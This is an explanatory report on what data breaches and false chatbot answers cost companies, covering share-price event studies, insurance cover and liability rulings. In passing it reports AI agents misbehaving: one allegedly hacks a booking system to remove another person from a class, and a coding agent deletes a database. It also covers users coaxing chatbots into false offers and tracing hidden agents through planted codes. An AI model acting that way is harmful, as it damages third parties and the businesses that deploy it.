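Outsiders rarely see a company's cancellation records, but they can look up its share price if it is listed. If investors expect a breach or a false answer to drive customers away, the shares should fall soon after the news, long before the lost sales appear in the accounts. Share prices provide fairly good evidence about breaches at large companies, but much less about false answers. Insurance may also provide prices, because an insurer has to estimate the cost of errors and attacks before agreeing to cover them.

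### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to any one incident. An event study is meant to remove some of that movement by comparing a share's actual return (its percentage gain or loss) with the return it would probably have had without the news.

1. Researchers take a period before the event and measure how the share usually moves with the market. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a finance paper about a different kind of event, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days beforehand. This gives two numbers for each company. Beta (β) is how strongly the share responds to the market, and alpha (α) is its average daily return when the market doesn't move.
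2. They use those numbers and the market's return to predict the share's return on each day around the event.
3. They subtract the prediction from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
4. They add up the abnormal returns to get the cumulative abnormal return.

As formulas:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

cumulative abnormal return = sum of the abnormal returns over the chosen days

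Suppose a company worth $10 billion announces a breach. Its alpha is zero and its beta is 1.2, so its shares usually move 1.2% when the market moves 1%.

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Announcement | −1.0% | −1.2% | −3.2% | −2.0% |
| Day after | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.9% | −0.3% |
| Total | | −1.2% | −3.7% | −2.5% |

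The shares fell by 3.7% in total, but the market accounts for 1.2 points of that. The other 2.5% is worth about $250 million.

That figure is still unreliable for a single company. If the share's abnormal returns typically vary by 2% a day, they vary by about 3.5% over three days (2% × √3), so a 2.5% fall could easily be chance. Averaging over 100 unrelated companies reduces the typical error to about 0.35%, small enough to detect an average fall of 1%. Event studies are therefore much better at estimating the average cost of a kind of incident than the cost of a particular one.

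The result also measures only the loss to shareholders. When a bank's customers lose money in a breach and never get it back, their loss affects the share price only if investors expect it to cost the bank money, for example through lawsuits or closed accounts.

### What breaches do to share prices

The best-known recent study of breaches is *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021). It measured how share prices reacted to 165 attacks between 2005 and 2017 in which outsiders obtained personal information from American companies. The average cumulative abnormal return over three days was −0.84%.

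The fall in share price varied with the kind of data exposed. Kamiya and colleagues found an average fall of 1.09% over three days in the 118 attacks that exposed financial information, such as bank details or social security numbers. In the other 47 attacks, the average fall was 0.23%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for differences between the companies.

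An earlier draft, *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (2018), calculates an average loss of $495 million per attack by multiplying the companies' average value of $58.93 billion by the average fall of 0.84%. This would overstate the typical dollar loss if smaller companies suffer larger percentage falls, as some other studies suggest.

Kamiya and colleagues' most relevant finding for trust is that shareholders lost far more than the attacks cost in direct expenses. For 75 attacks followed by a fall in the share price, either at once or after later news, losses in market value totaled $104 billion. Investigations, repairs, legal penalties and similar costs came to about 1% of that. A 2013 attack on the retailer Target exposed the personal information of about 70 million customers. Target's market value fell by about $890 million on the day it first disclosed the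 breach, and it later reported $292 million in related expenses.

The other 99% is not a reliable measure of the cost of lost trust, for two reasons. First, cost information was available for only 21 of the 75 attacks, and the calculation in effect counts the costs of the other 54 as zero. Among those 21, the unexplained share was about 93%. Second, the sample includes only attacks that were followed by falling share prices. Even if attacks had no effect, about half the shares would fall by chance, and adding up only those would show a large loss.

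The unexplained part also covers more than trust, since investors may expect future attacks, higher security spending or lawsuits that nobody has filed yet. But some of it probably reflects customers' reactions, because it was larger at companies whose sales growth slowed more after the attack. Competitors' shares also fell, by an average of 0.37% over three days. This resembles the way distrust spread from one organisation's algorithm to another's in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, although here investors changed their minds.

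Later work makes the average fall look less certain. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, used news reports from 2012 to 2022 and found an average fall of 0.89%, almost the same as in the older study. The overall fall was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for two problems. Share prices swing more than usual around such news, and incidents often affect similar companies whose shares move together, so 100 incidents provide less information than 100 unrelated ones. Data breaches still stood out, with an average loss of 1.3%, and companies in the health sector lost 5.2%. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, had no detectable effect on share prices.

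So investors seem to care more about exposed data than about cyberattacks in general. This could be because exposed data damages customers' trust, or because lawsuits over the data are costly.

Cybersecurity incidents may hit small companies' share prices hardest. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, studied 54 incidents that companies had reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as important to investors. Shares fell by 3.07% on average between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49%, while larger ones rose by 0.43%. However, Block did not subtract the overall market's movement. He also grouped companies by their value when he collected the data, not when the incident happened, so a company could be counted as small because its shares had collapsed since the incident.

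Some estimates are much larger. Canadian Underwriter (2025) reports that, according to the insurance broker Aon, cyber events causing reputational damage lower a company's share value by an average of 27%. That average covers only events that damaged a reputation, so it isn't the expected cost of a breach. Aon also sells protection against such events. ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026) found that American companies underperformed the market after incidents affecting at least 10,000 people, and that the effect lasted. Over longer periods, though, more unrelated news can affect the share price.

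### Asking breached companies what they lost

Surveys can include companies without publicly traded shares. The best-known survey is IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and puts the average cost at $4.99 million per breach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026).

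IBM (2026) attributes 63% of the cost to lost business and "detection and escalation" combined. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts their total at about $3.18 million and includes lost sales, departing customers and damage to reputation in lost business. The 63% is a generous upper limit on the share due to lost trust, because detecting and investigating a breach costs money even if every customer stays, and some sales are lost because the systems are down.

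IBM sponsors the report and sells security products, so it benefits when breaches look expensive. In earlier editions, researchers interviewed staff at breached organisations and built the totals from their estimates. An employee may know what the investigators charged, but can only guess how many customers left because of the breach. So the lost-business figure has much the same weakness as an estimate of how many people left Cursor over its invented device rule. There is no comparable annual survey of what false answers cost.

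### What AI incidents do to share prices

The few event studies of AI incidents also find that share prices fall. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Smaller companies lost more, as in Block's breach data, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect on company value, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness, in that order.

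This result is the closest thing to a direct comparison between the two kinds of harm, and it suggests that investors may punish an inaccurate AI service more than one that violates privacy. But it is only a ranking, so it doesn't show how large the difference is. Privacy failures of AI services also differ from breaches, since an AI system can misuse personal data without anyone breaking in. The result is a good reason not to assume that false answers cost companies less than breaches, but it doesn't prove that they cost more.

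Share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that risk, according to Allmendinger and colleagues' summary of Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026). One explanation is that investors had allowed for the risk when they bought the shares, so they learned little from the incident. This matches a prediction in Kamiya and colleagues' theoretical model, in which an attack does not damage a company's reputation if everyone already understood the risk.

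The smaller fall in share price could have other explanations. Companies that disclose AI risks may be larger, and a mistake of a given size matters less to a large company. They may also have more careful lawyers or better ways of handling a failure. Many disclosures are so vague that investors could hardly have used them to predict a particular error. A smaller fall also doesn't mean less harm, because a warning in an annual report doesn't help a customer who receives a false answer.

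*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports the largest estimate, an average short-term loss of 21.04%, which is roughly 20 times the usual estimate for breaches. The study covers only five companies, so two of them losing about half their value would produce that average even if the other three lost nothing. An estimate so far above the usual one needs evidence from far more companies.

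### The $100 billion mistake that may not have cost $100 billion

In February 2023, Google published an advertisement for its new chatbot, Bard. Asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old, Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took the first such pictures in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value that day, according to Inquirer Business' *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023).

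The false answer may not have caused all of the fall in Google's share price. Google also presented its AI plans in Paris that day, and its shares slid during the event. CNBC's *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google's A.I. event* (2023) quotes analysts at the investment bank Evercore who saw "little incremental news" in the presentation and thought this might have contributed to the fall. Microsoft had shown its own AI search engine the day before, and investors were already worried that it would take business from Google, whose latest quarterly results had disappointed them.

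An event study using daily prices can't separate these causes. The calculation above would give Alphabet a large negative abnormal return for 8 February, but that return would combine the effects of the error, the presentation and any continuing reaction to Microsoft. Minute-by-minute prices might have helped if the news items had been hours apart. But the error came to light just before the presentation, and investors may also have judged the presentation more harshly because of it.

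Alphabet's shares later moved just as sharply on good news, adding $115 billion to the company's value in May 2023 after it announced new AI tools (Fortune, 2023). Investors seem to have been betting on which company would win in AI search, and they took the telescope answer as a hint. Bard was not yet open to the public, so no customer could have relied on it. The episode is a poor guide to what a company would lose if its support bot misled a customer, because investors don't judge an airline's prospects by whether it has the best chatbot.

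News about AI can also distort the market return in the calculation. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the economics consultancy Brattle, says that such news can move whole industries and the index that researchers use for comparison. Suppose a company's shares fall by 5% after an AI error, and worries about other companies' AI pull the index down by 1%. With a beta of 1, the event study counts that 1% as ordinary market movement and reports a loss of only 4%. If investors instead move their money to competitors and the index rises, the estimate will be too high.

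### Which insurance policy would pay?

If a company's bot promises a customer a refund that the company doesn't offer, three common kinds of business insurance might seem relevant. Each has a different trigger, meaning the event that must happen before the insurer pays. Policy wordings vary, so the table shows only the usual position.

| Policy | Usual trigger | False refund promise | Theft of customer records |
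|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A security failure or privacy incident | Usually not covered | Usually covered |
| Professional liability | A claim that a mistake in the company's professional services caused a financial loss | Possibly covered | Sometimes covered |
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, or certain other wrongs such as defamation | Usually not covered | Usually not covered |

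A cyber policy typically pays for investigators, lawyers, notices to customers and lost income after an attack. Some policies also cover accidental system failures, which might help a company whose coding agent deletes its database. The refund promise would not trigger the policy, because the system worked, nobody broke in and no data were lost.

General liability insurance covers injuries, such as when a customer slips on a wet floor, and damage to property. A customer who loses $650 has suffered neither. The policy's defamation coverage could apply if a bot calls an honest business a scam, but it does not apply to a refund.

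Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, fits best because it covers mistakes that cost other people money, but the policy usually lists the services it covers. A consultancy's report clearly counts as a professional service, but an airline's answers to questions about fares may not. Many policies also exclude promises that go beyond the company's ordinary legal duties, as well as refunds of the company's own fees, so the insurer could argue that the airline is merely paying back part of a ticket price. This argument is affected by how courts classify the customer's claim, and misrepresentation is probably easier to insure than breach of contract.

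The insurer's payout also depends on the deductible, the part of each claim that the company pays itself. With a deductible of $10,000, a thousand separate claims of $650 would cost the company $650,000 and the insurer nothing. If the policy treats claims with the same cause as one claim, the company would pay $10,000 and the insurer $640,000, up to the policy's limit. For small repeated errors, the definition of a single claim can matter more than whether the policy mentions AI.

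### New exclusions and new cover

Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, has offered generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies. One removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation-type claims arising from generative AI, and a narrower one removes cover only for the defamation-type claims.

These exclusions make little difference to the refund promise, because general liability insurance would rarely have covered it anyway. They matter more to someone a chatbot has defamed, since a small company without insurance may be unable to pay damages. An exclusion in professional liability policies would leave more false answers uninsured. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted one that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

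Insurers and policyholders could disagree about what counts as AI. An exclusion limited to generative AI might not apply to a chatbot that selects from prepared answers, and it was never clear which kind of chatbot Air Canada had used. An exclusion for AI in general could affect much more of a company's business, including software it has used for years.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes insurers, courts and regulators as "sending businesses the bill" for chatbots' invented answers. Insurers do this when they exclude such claims from a policy, which leaves the company to pay them, but an exclusion doesn't show that the insurer expects large losses. Insurers set a premium by estimating how often claims will occur and how much each will cost, then adding their expenses and a margin. If one company in a hundred has a $1 million claim each year, the expected cost is $10,000 per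 company. Insurers have little history of claims over false answers from which to estimate their frequency or cost.

Insurers may also worry that many claims will arrive at once. An office fire in Leeds does not make one in Toronto more likely, but thousands of companies may run their chatbots on the same provider's model. If an update makes that model worse, all of them could start giving false answers in the same week. An insurer might refuse this risk even if the average loss were modest.

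Other insurers have begun to cover AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses AI systems, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. It was designed to pay legal costs and damages when an AI system harmed a customer or another third party by performing worse than expected. At launch, a single wrong answer was not enough for a payout, because the system had to perform below the level Armilla had assessed beforehand.

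That condition makes the risk easier to price, but it limits the cover to unexpected declines in quality, which leaves much of the harm uninsured. Suppose Armilla had assessed a bot as right 95% of the time. The company using it could have a valid claim if accuracy fell to 85%. But even at 95%, the bot would give 50,000 wrong answers for every million questions, and the company would have to pay for their consequences itself.

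### Losses without a price

An event study requires publicly traded shares, so it leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, was also private in April 2025. Investors value private companies when they buy a stake, which may happen months after an incident. By then, growth or a new product can easily outweigh the loss of a few subscribers. If small companies suffer larger falls, as Song and colleagues and Block found, a single error may matter most for the companies that event studies leave out.

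Most false answers are far too small to affect a listed company's share price. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) puts Air Canada's refund liability at US$482, not counting legal costs. If a company is worth $5 billion, a 0.1% fall in its share price erases $5 million of market value. It would take more than 10,000 errors of that size to cost as much, and an event study could not reliably detect a fall that small.

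Repeated errors also have no announcement date around which to measure abnormal returns. If a bot gives 30 customers a day the wrong refund rule for a year, it misinforms about 11,000 people. The lost sales will eventually reduce profits, but investors may blame prices or competition. A breach affecting as many people would probably have a disclosure date and press coverage, and be included in later studies of share prices.

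## Who is liable when a customer relies on a false answer?

When an insurer won't cover a chatbot's mistake, the law decides whether the company or the customer bears the loss. In the Air Canada case, a small-claims tribunal in one Canadian province held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot, but no other court has to follow that decision. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicted that the eventual rules on AI and corporate liability "probably won't be written in small claims court".

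Legal academics had doubts too. Steve Hedley, who started the email exchange *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thought the tribunal's analysis was rather superficial. In the same exchange, Low (2024) wondered what contract terms the airline had failed to produce and whether they would have been enforceable against a consumer.

Few courts have faced the same question since. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar American decision as of June. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) knew of no reported South African case by October, but thought courts there might well reason as the tribunal did.

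### Later rulings in Germany and China

The closest later case is from Germany and involves Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two doctors. In April 2025 its chatbot told a user that both doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither was. In reply to two further questions, it gave the doctors specialist titles that do not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

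The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company in May 2026. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided what it would say. The judges replied that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could steer it. After the association complained, Aesthetify had quickly stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the word "Facharzt" (specialist).

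Aesthetify also pointed out that an outside firm had built the chatbot, using only Aesthetify's own web pages, which contained no false claims about the two doctors. The judges still held Aesthetify responsible for its contractor's work. Finally, Aesthetify argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes. The judges found no basis for this claim and added that a company would be unlikely to put a chatbot on its website if its customers distrusted the answers.

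The Canadian tribunal found Air Canada careless, partly because the airline offered no evidence of care. In the German case, the association asked for an order to stop the false claims, which did not require the court to find carelessness. A German consumer who wants damages for a misleading commercial practice has to show intent or negligence. DLA Piper's suggestion that the two decisions may show courts "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they were careful, therefore goes a little too far. The German ruling is also not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

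A Chinese court reached the opposite result in January 2026, ruling against a user who had sued over a false answer from an AI app. He had asked about a university, and the app described a campus that does not exist. When he challenged the answer, the app promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan, according to Sixth Tone.

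Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* explains the court's ruling that an AI system is not a legal person and can't make a promise on its provider's behalf. The user therefore had to prove that the provider was at fault. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that he also failed to show any real harm.

Both the Canadian tribunal and the Hangzhou court refused to treat the AI as a separate legal person. The tribunal treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own, while the Hangzhou court found that the app's words were not a promise by anyone. The facts explain much of the difference between the rulings. Air Canada's chatbot was answering questions about Air Canada's fares, which the airline could easily have checked. The Chinese provider ran a general-purpose app that might be asked about any Chinese university. If the university's own chatbot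 had invented the campus, the case would have been much more like Moffatt's.

### Four routes to a remedy

A false answer can break several kinds of law at once. The details vary by country, but the usual requirements are these:

| Route | What the claimant must show | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | A careless false statement, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss | Money to undo the loss |
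| Contract | A promise that became part of a contract, which the company then broke | The promised benefit or its value |
| Consumer protection enforcement | A practice likely to mislead consumers; a regulator or consumer group often brings the case | An order to stop, a fine, sometimes refunds |
| Product liability | A defective product that caused injury or damaged property or, in the EU, data | Compensation for that damage |

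### Misrepresentation

Moffatt won on this basis, but other customers' claims could fail if the company was not careless. Suppose a company tests its bot thoroughly, checks samples of its answers every week and fixes errors promptly. The bot may still mislead one customer in ten thousand. That customer has lost as much as Moffatt did, but the company may have taken reasonable care.

English law gives more protection to customers who entered into a contract because of a false statement. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the company has to pay damages unless it proves that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds for believing it. A company would probably struggle to prove this about a false policy its bot had just generated, because nobody at the company had heard of it.

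The customer must also have suffered a loss that a court can measure. Damages for misrepresentation aim to put people where they would have been without the false statement. The Civil Resolution Tribunal stated that principle and accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. On a strict reading, Moffatt's loss was therefore the ticket price minus the value of the trip. The tribunal instead awarded the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare, which was in effect what the chatbot had promised.

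This route doesn't work well for people who hear a false answer secondhand. A programmer who cancelled Cursor after reading about the one-device rule on Reddit would have to show that the company owed a duty to people its bot had never written to. Someone who only stopped paying for a product may also have no financial loss to claim.

### Contracts and obvious mistakes

A customer who sues for breach of contract has to prove that the company made a promise that became part of the deal, but not that the company was careless. Courts have long accepted that companies can make contracts through machines. An English judge explained in 1971 that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by having it ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting the money in.

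British consumers have extra protection under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Anything said or written to a consumer on a company's behalf about its service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. A chatbot's answer about refunds could well qualify.

The main limit is that customers can't hold a company to an offer they know is a mistake. In *Digilandmall* (2005), a Singapore case, an online shop priced printers worth S$3,854 at S$66, and buyers ordered them by the hundred. The court refused to enforce the sales. Under its test, judges may conclude a buyer knew of the mistake if the buyer was probably aware of it, and deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge.

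The man who got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to offer a Tahoe for one dollar would fail that test. The customer who spent an hour coaxing a British shop's bot into an 80% discount would probably fail it too. BMW Toronto's offer is harder to classify because, although it was about $7,000 too high, a private owner might not know what a dealer would pay for a used X3. The dealership could have argued instead that there was no contract yet, since the chatbot had invited the customer to come in and "lock in" the price.

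Knowledge of a mistake is harder to judge when software is on both sides of the deal. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to sell ether for 10 bitcoin each if other orders on the exchange ran out. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update several of its systems, and its software bought ether from B2C2 at that price on behalf of other customers. The price was about 250 times the market rate, according to Asia Law Network.

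Quoine cancelled the trades, although its own terms made completed orders irreversible. B2C2 sued and won, with four of the five appeal judges in its favour. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. The majority rejected this for two reasons:

1. A mistake makes a contract void only if it concerns a term of the contract. Both programs had set the price exactly as their programmers intended. The buyers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly.
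2. No person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges looked at what its programmer had known, from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such a price, and had meant to exploit that. They found that he had not.

*Algorithmic contracts* explains that the dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let a court set a contract aside if any reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen that something had gone badly wrong.

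*Quoine* applies only imperfectly to chatbots. The majority based its reasoning on deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, whereas a language model may not. Most chatbot cases also involve a human customer, so a court can ask what that person knew.

The decision matters more if customers send AI agents to do their shopping. Suppose a shop's agent wrongly offers a £1,500 laptop for £15, and a customer's agent buys it before anyone notices. This mistake does concern the price, so the majority's first reason wouldn't apply. Under its second reason, the shop might still have to deliver the laptop unless the buyer's side had set out to exploit such errors. Under Mance's approach, the shop could probably cancel. His rule seems better suited to agents that make things up, because owners can't foresee each error when they set up an agent.

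### Regulators and laws against blaming the machine

Consumer protection law can stop a false answer before anyone loses money. In the Aesthetify case, nobody had to show that a patient had believed the chatbot. The company had to pay the association €260 for the cost of its warning letter, and it faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it culpably repeats the claims. But a patient who had booked a treatment because of those answers would have received nothing from the case.

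Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. Its 2026 guidance on AI agents says businesses are responsible for an agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent.

American guidance is patchier. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2023 that banks risk breaking the law when their chatbots give customers inaccurate information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against any deceptive business practice, but its AI cases have mostly concerned what companies claim about their products. In 2025 it finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 over its advertising of a "robot lawyer".

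Some states have also passed laws to stop companies from blaming the AI. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Utah's rule, which dates from *S.B. 149* of 2024, is narrower. Under the current Utah Code, a company can't defend itself by showing that generative AI made the unlawful statement or did the unlawful act. The rule applies only to the consumer protection laws that one state agency enforces, so it would not help a customer with an ordinary negligence claim.

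These laws probably change the outcome of few cases. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, found no examples of a defendant winning with such a defence and noted that people who sue still have to prove every part of their case. Business groups worried that the bill would stop companies from presenting any evidence about how an AI system worked. The final law expressly allows evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and other people's share of the fault.

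If Moffatt had sued in California under AB 316, Air Canada could not have defended itself by arguing that the chatbot acted independently. It could still have tried to show that it had tested the chatbot carefully, the argument Sookman thought it should have made in the actual case.

From 1 January 2027, California will also require businesses with more than $500 million in revenue to connect a customer with a person or arrange a call back within 15 minutes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The fine is up to $5,000 per violation. The rule could have helped Daniel Fisk Bennett, who spent days messaging Meta's support agent, but it won't help a customer who believes a false answer and so never asks for a person.

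### Why product liability rarely covers a false answer

Product liability looks attractive because the injured person usually doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier to bring over AI, since it treats software as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date.

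A claimant under the directive has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This could help a claimant who cannot find out why a model behaved as it did.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but not purely financial losses. A European passenger in Moffatt's position would therefore get nothing under it, and neither would a company whose reputation had suffered.

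The directive allows only individuals to claim for lost data, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. If an AI agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may be able to claim the cost of recovering them. PocketOS, a business that lost three months of car rental bookings, could not make such a claim in Europe.

American courts generally apply a similar limit and don't let people use product liability to recover purely financial losses. The Hangzhou court ruled out product liability because it classed generative AI as a service. The EU considered a separate law to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Customers who lose only money therefore have to rely mostly on contract, misrepresentation and consumer law.

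### Should the law treat AI agents as the company's agents?

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue more broadly that an AI agent is an agent of the person or organisation that deploys it, and that the law should treat it as one. A company is liable for inaccurate summaries by its human writers and bound by contracts its human representatives sign. If it could escape both obligations by using AI, it would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software.

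The incentive argument is persuasive, because the deployer can check its own refund policy far more easily than each of its customers can. Other supporters of liability also make this argument. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial reason to find risks and test for them before release. The comparison with a human agent is more doubtful.

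In law, an agent is normally someone who agrees to act for another person or a company, and the company is bound only by what the agent has, or appears to have, authority to do. If courts applied those rules to chatbots, a company could argue that its bot had no authority to offer refunds. That argument would often fail, because a customer can reasonably assume that a support bot may explain company policy. But judges in Canada and Germany treated the chatbot as part of the company's own communications, and under that approach the company can't argue that the bot lacked authority. Schneier and Sanders could reach the result they want more directly by dropping the word "agent".

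Their rule could also hurt consumers who use their own agents. Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa, which is building shopping agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility when an agent buys something the customer doesn't want. If an agent acts for whoever deploys it, the customer might count as the deployer and have to pay. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else from the class. It is not obvious whether he, the agent's provider or both should be liable.

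Another objection is that liability could make useful services too expensive. The Hangzhou court warned that strict liability might hold back innovation. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that many uses of AI might stop being viable, but say they are "OK with this outcome".

The cost of liability depends heavily on what the bot does. Suppose one answer in a thousand costs a customer $100. Full liability then adds 10 cents per answer, and a company that saves $2 per question by using the bot would keep it. If one answer in a thousand from an AI doctor causes a $100,000 injury, liability adds $100 per answer and the service might close. Whether that would be a good result depends on whether patients went to a better doctor or went without advice.

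This objection is weak for ordinary customer service, because the company is already liable for its human staff, and a bot that makes fewer mistakes than the staff would reduce the company's legal costs. The objection is stronger for free, general-purpose assistants, whose providers earn little from each answer and can't check facts about every company or university in advance. A sensible rule could therefore be strict about what a company's bot says about the company itself and more lenient about other chatbot answers.

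### Passing the loss to the provider

A deployer that has compensated a customer can sometimes recover the money from the chatbot's developer, according to Laura Gallagher, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks*. Her colleague Lucia Dorian expects courts to hold the deployer responsible at first, especially towards consumers, and cases to get more complicated when one company develops a tool and another uses it.

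The contract between the two companies usually matters most. In *You can't blame the AI*, Heaton (2026) writes that suppliers have "almost certainly" written their terms to make the deployer responsible for accuracy. He sells AI consulting and cites no contract, but the claim is plausible because business software contracts commonly disclaim accuracy and cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If a company pays $20,000 a year for a bot that causes $150,000 in refunds, such a cap would leave it with at least $130,000 of the loss.

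Large deployers may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small shop probably has to accept the standard ones. The provider then has less financial reason to prevent false answers, even though it may be the only party able to improve the model. Competition still gives it some reason to prevent them, because deployers can switch to a more accurate provider if they can measure accuracy.

Sometimes the injured person can sue the supplier directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case about software that screens job applicants, the court let discrimination claims proceed against the supplier on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* considers this significant because it suggests that suppliers may be liable as well as deployers. But the court did not decide whether the supplier was liable, and the software allegedly made decisions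 for employers, which is very different from a support bot misstating a refund rule.

More companies may be involved when an agent uses several tools. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a paper by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority looks at how to divide responsibility among developers, tool providers, deployers and users, but does not settle the question. If an agent quotes a wrong price, the model may have invented it, a database may have been out of date or the deployer may have connected the two badly. Without logs from each part of the system, a court may be unable to tell which happened.

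### Finding out whose agent it was

Moffatt knew whom to sue because the chatbot was on Air Canada's website, but people who get a call or an email from an unknown agent may not know who is behind it. Chocron and colleagues explain that the person affected sees what the agent did, while the model's provider has logs that identify the account behind the agent, but neither can easily match the agent's actions to the account.

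One proposed way to trace an unidentified agent to an account is to put an unusual code in text the agent will read. Suppose such an agent keeps emailing a shop with false claims about an order. An authorised body, such as a law enforcement agency or a platform's abuse team, has the shop include an unusual reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, in its reply. When the agent reads the reply, it passes the code to its model, and the model provider's log records it. The authorised body then asks the provider to search its log for that code in the few minutes after the reply, which leads to the account.

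This method identified the right account almost every time in tests where the agent's owner wasn't trying to hide. An owner who is trying to hide could remove odd codes before the model sees them. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use signals that the agent needs to do its job, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Filtering those out also makes the agent worse at its task.

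The method can't trace an agent if its owner also runs the model, because then there is no outside provider with logs. It also works only if the agent reads something new, so it would not help with an agent that sent one false message and never came back. Investigations can already identify the owner in individual cases, but they are slow, and few people would start one over a $650 loss.

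## Who is liable when an AI system damages someone else's reputation?

Jake Moffatt had a screenshot of the Air Canada chatbot's answer, but people whom an AI system describes falsely to someone else usually have no such record, because they took no part in the conversation. Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, found out about one such falsehood after its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers explained that they had backed out after a Google search in which they read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, although the government had never sued it.

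An AI system can damage people's reputations however careful they are. UTS (2026) describes a Sydney newspaper designer who illustrated a story about a historical child murder and received the usual credit. Google's AI summaries then named the designer as the alleged murderer. Google corrected the error quickly.

A misled customer can often sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation. Wolf River and the illustrator could do neither, because they had not relied on Google's answer or bought anything from Google based on it. Their main option is defamation law, or its equivalent in other countries.

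### What a defamation claim requires

Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a ruling by a Delaware judge, lists five elements:

1. The statement is defamatory, meaning roughly that it would damage a person's reputation.
2. The defendant published it to a third party. One reader is enough.
3. It refers to the person who is suing.
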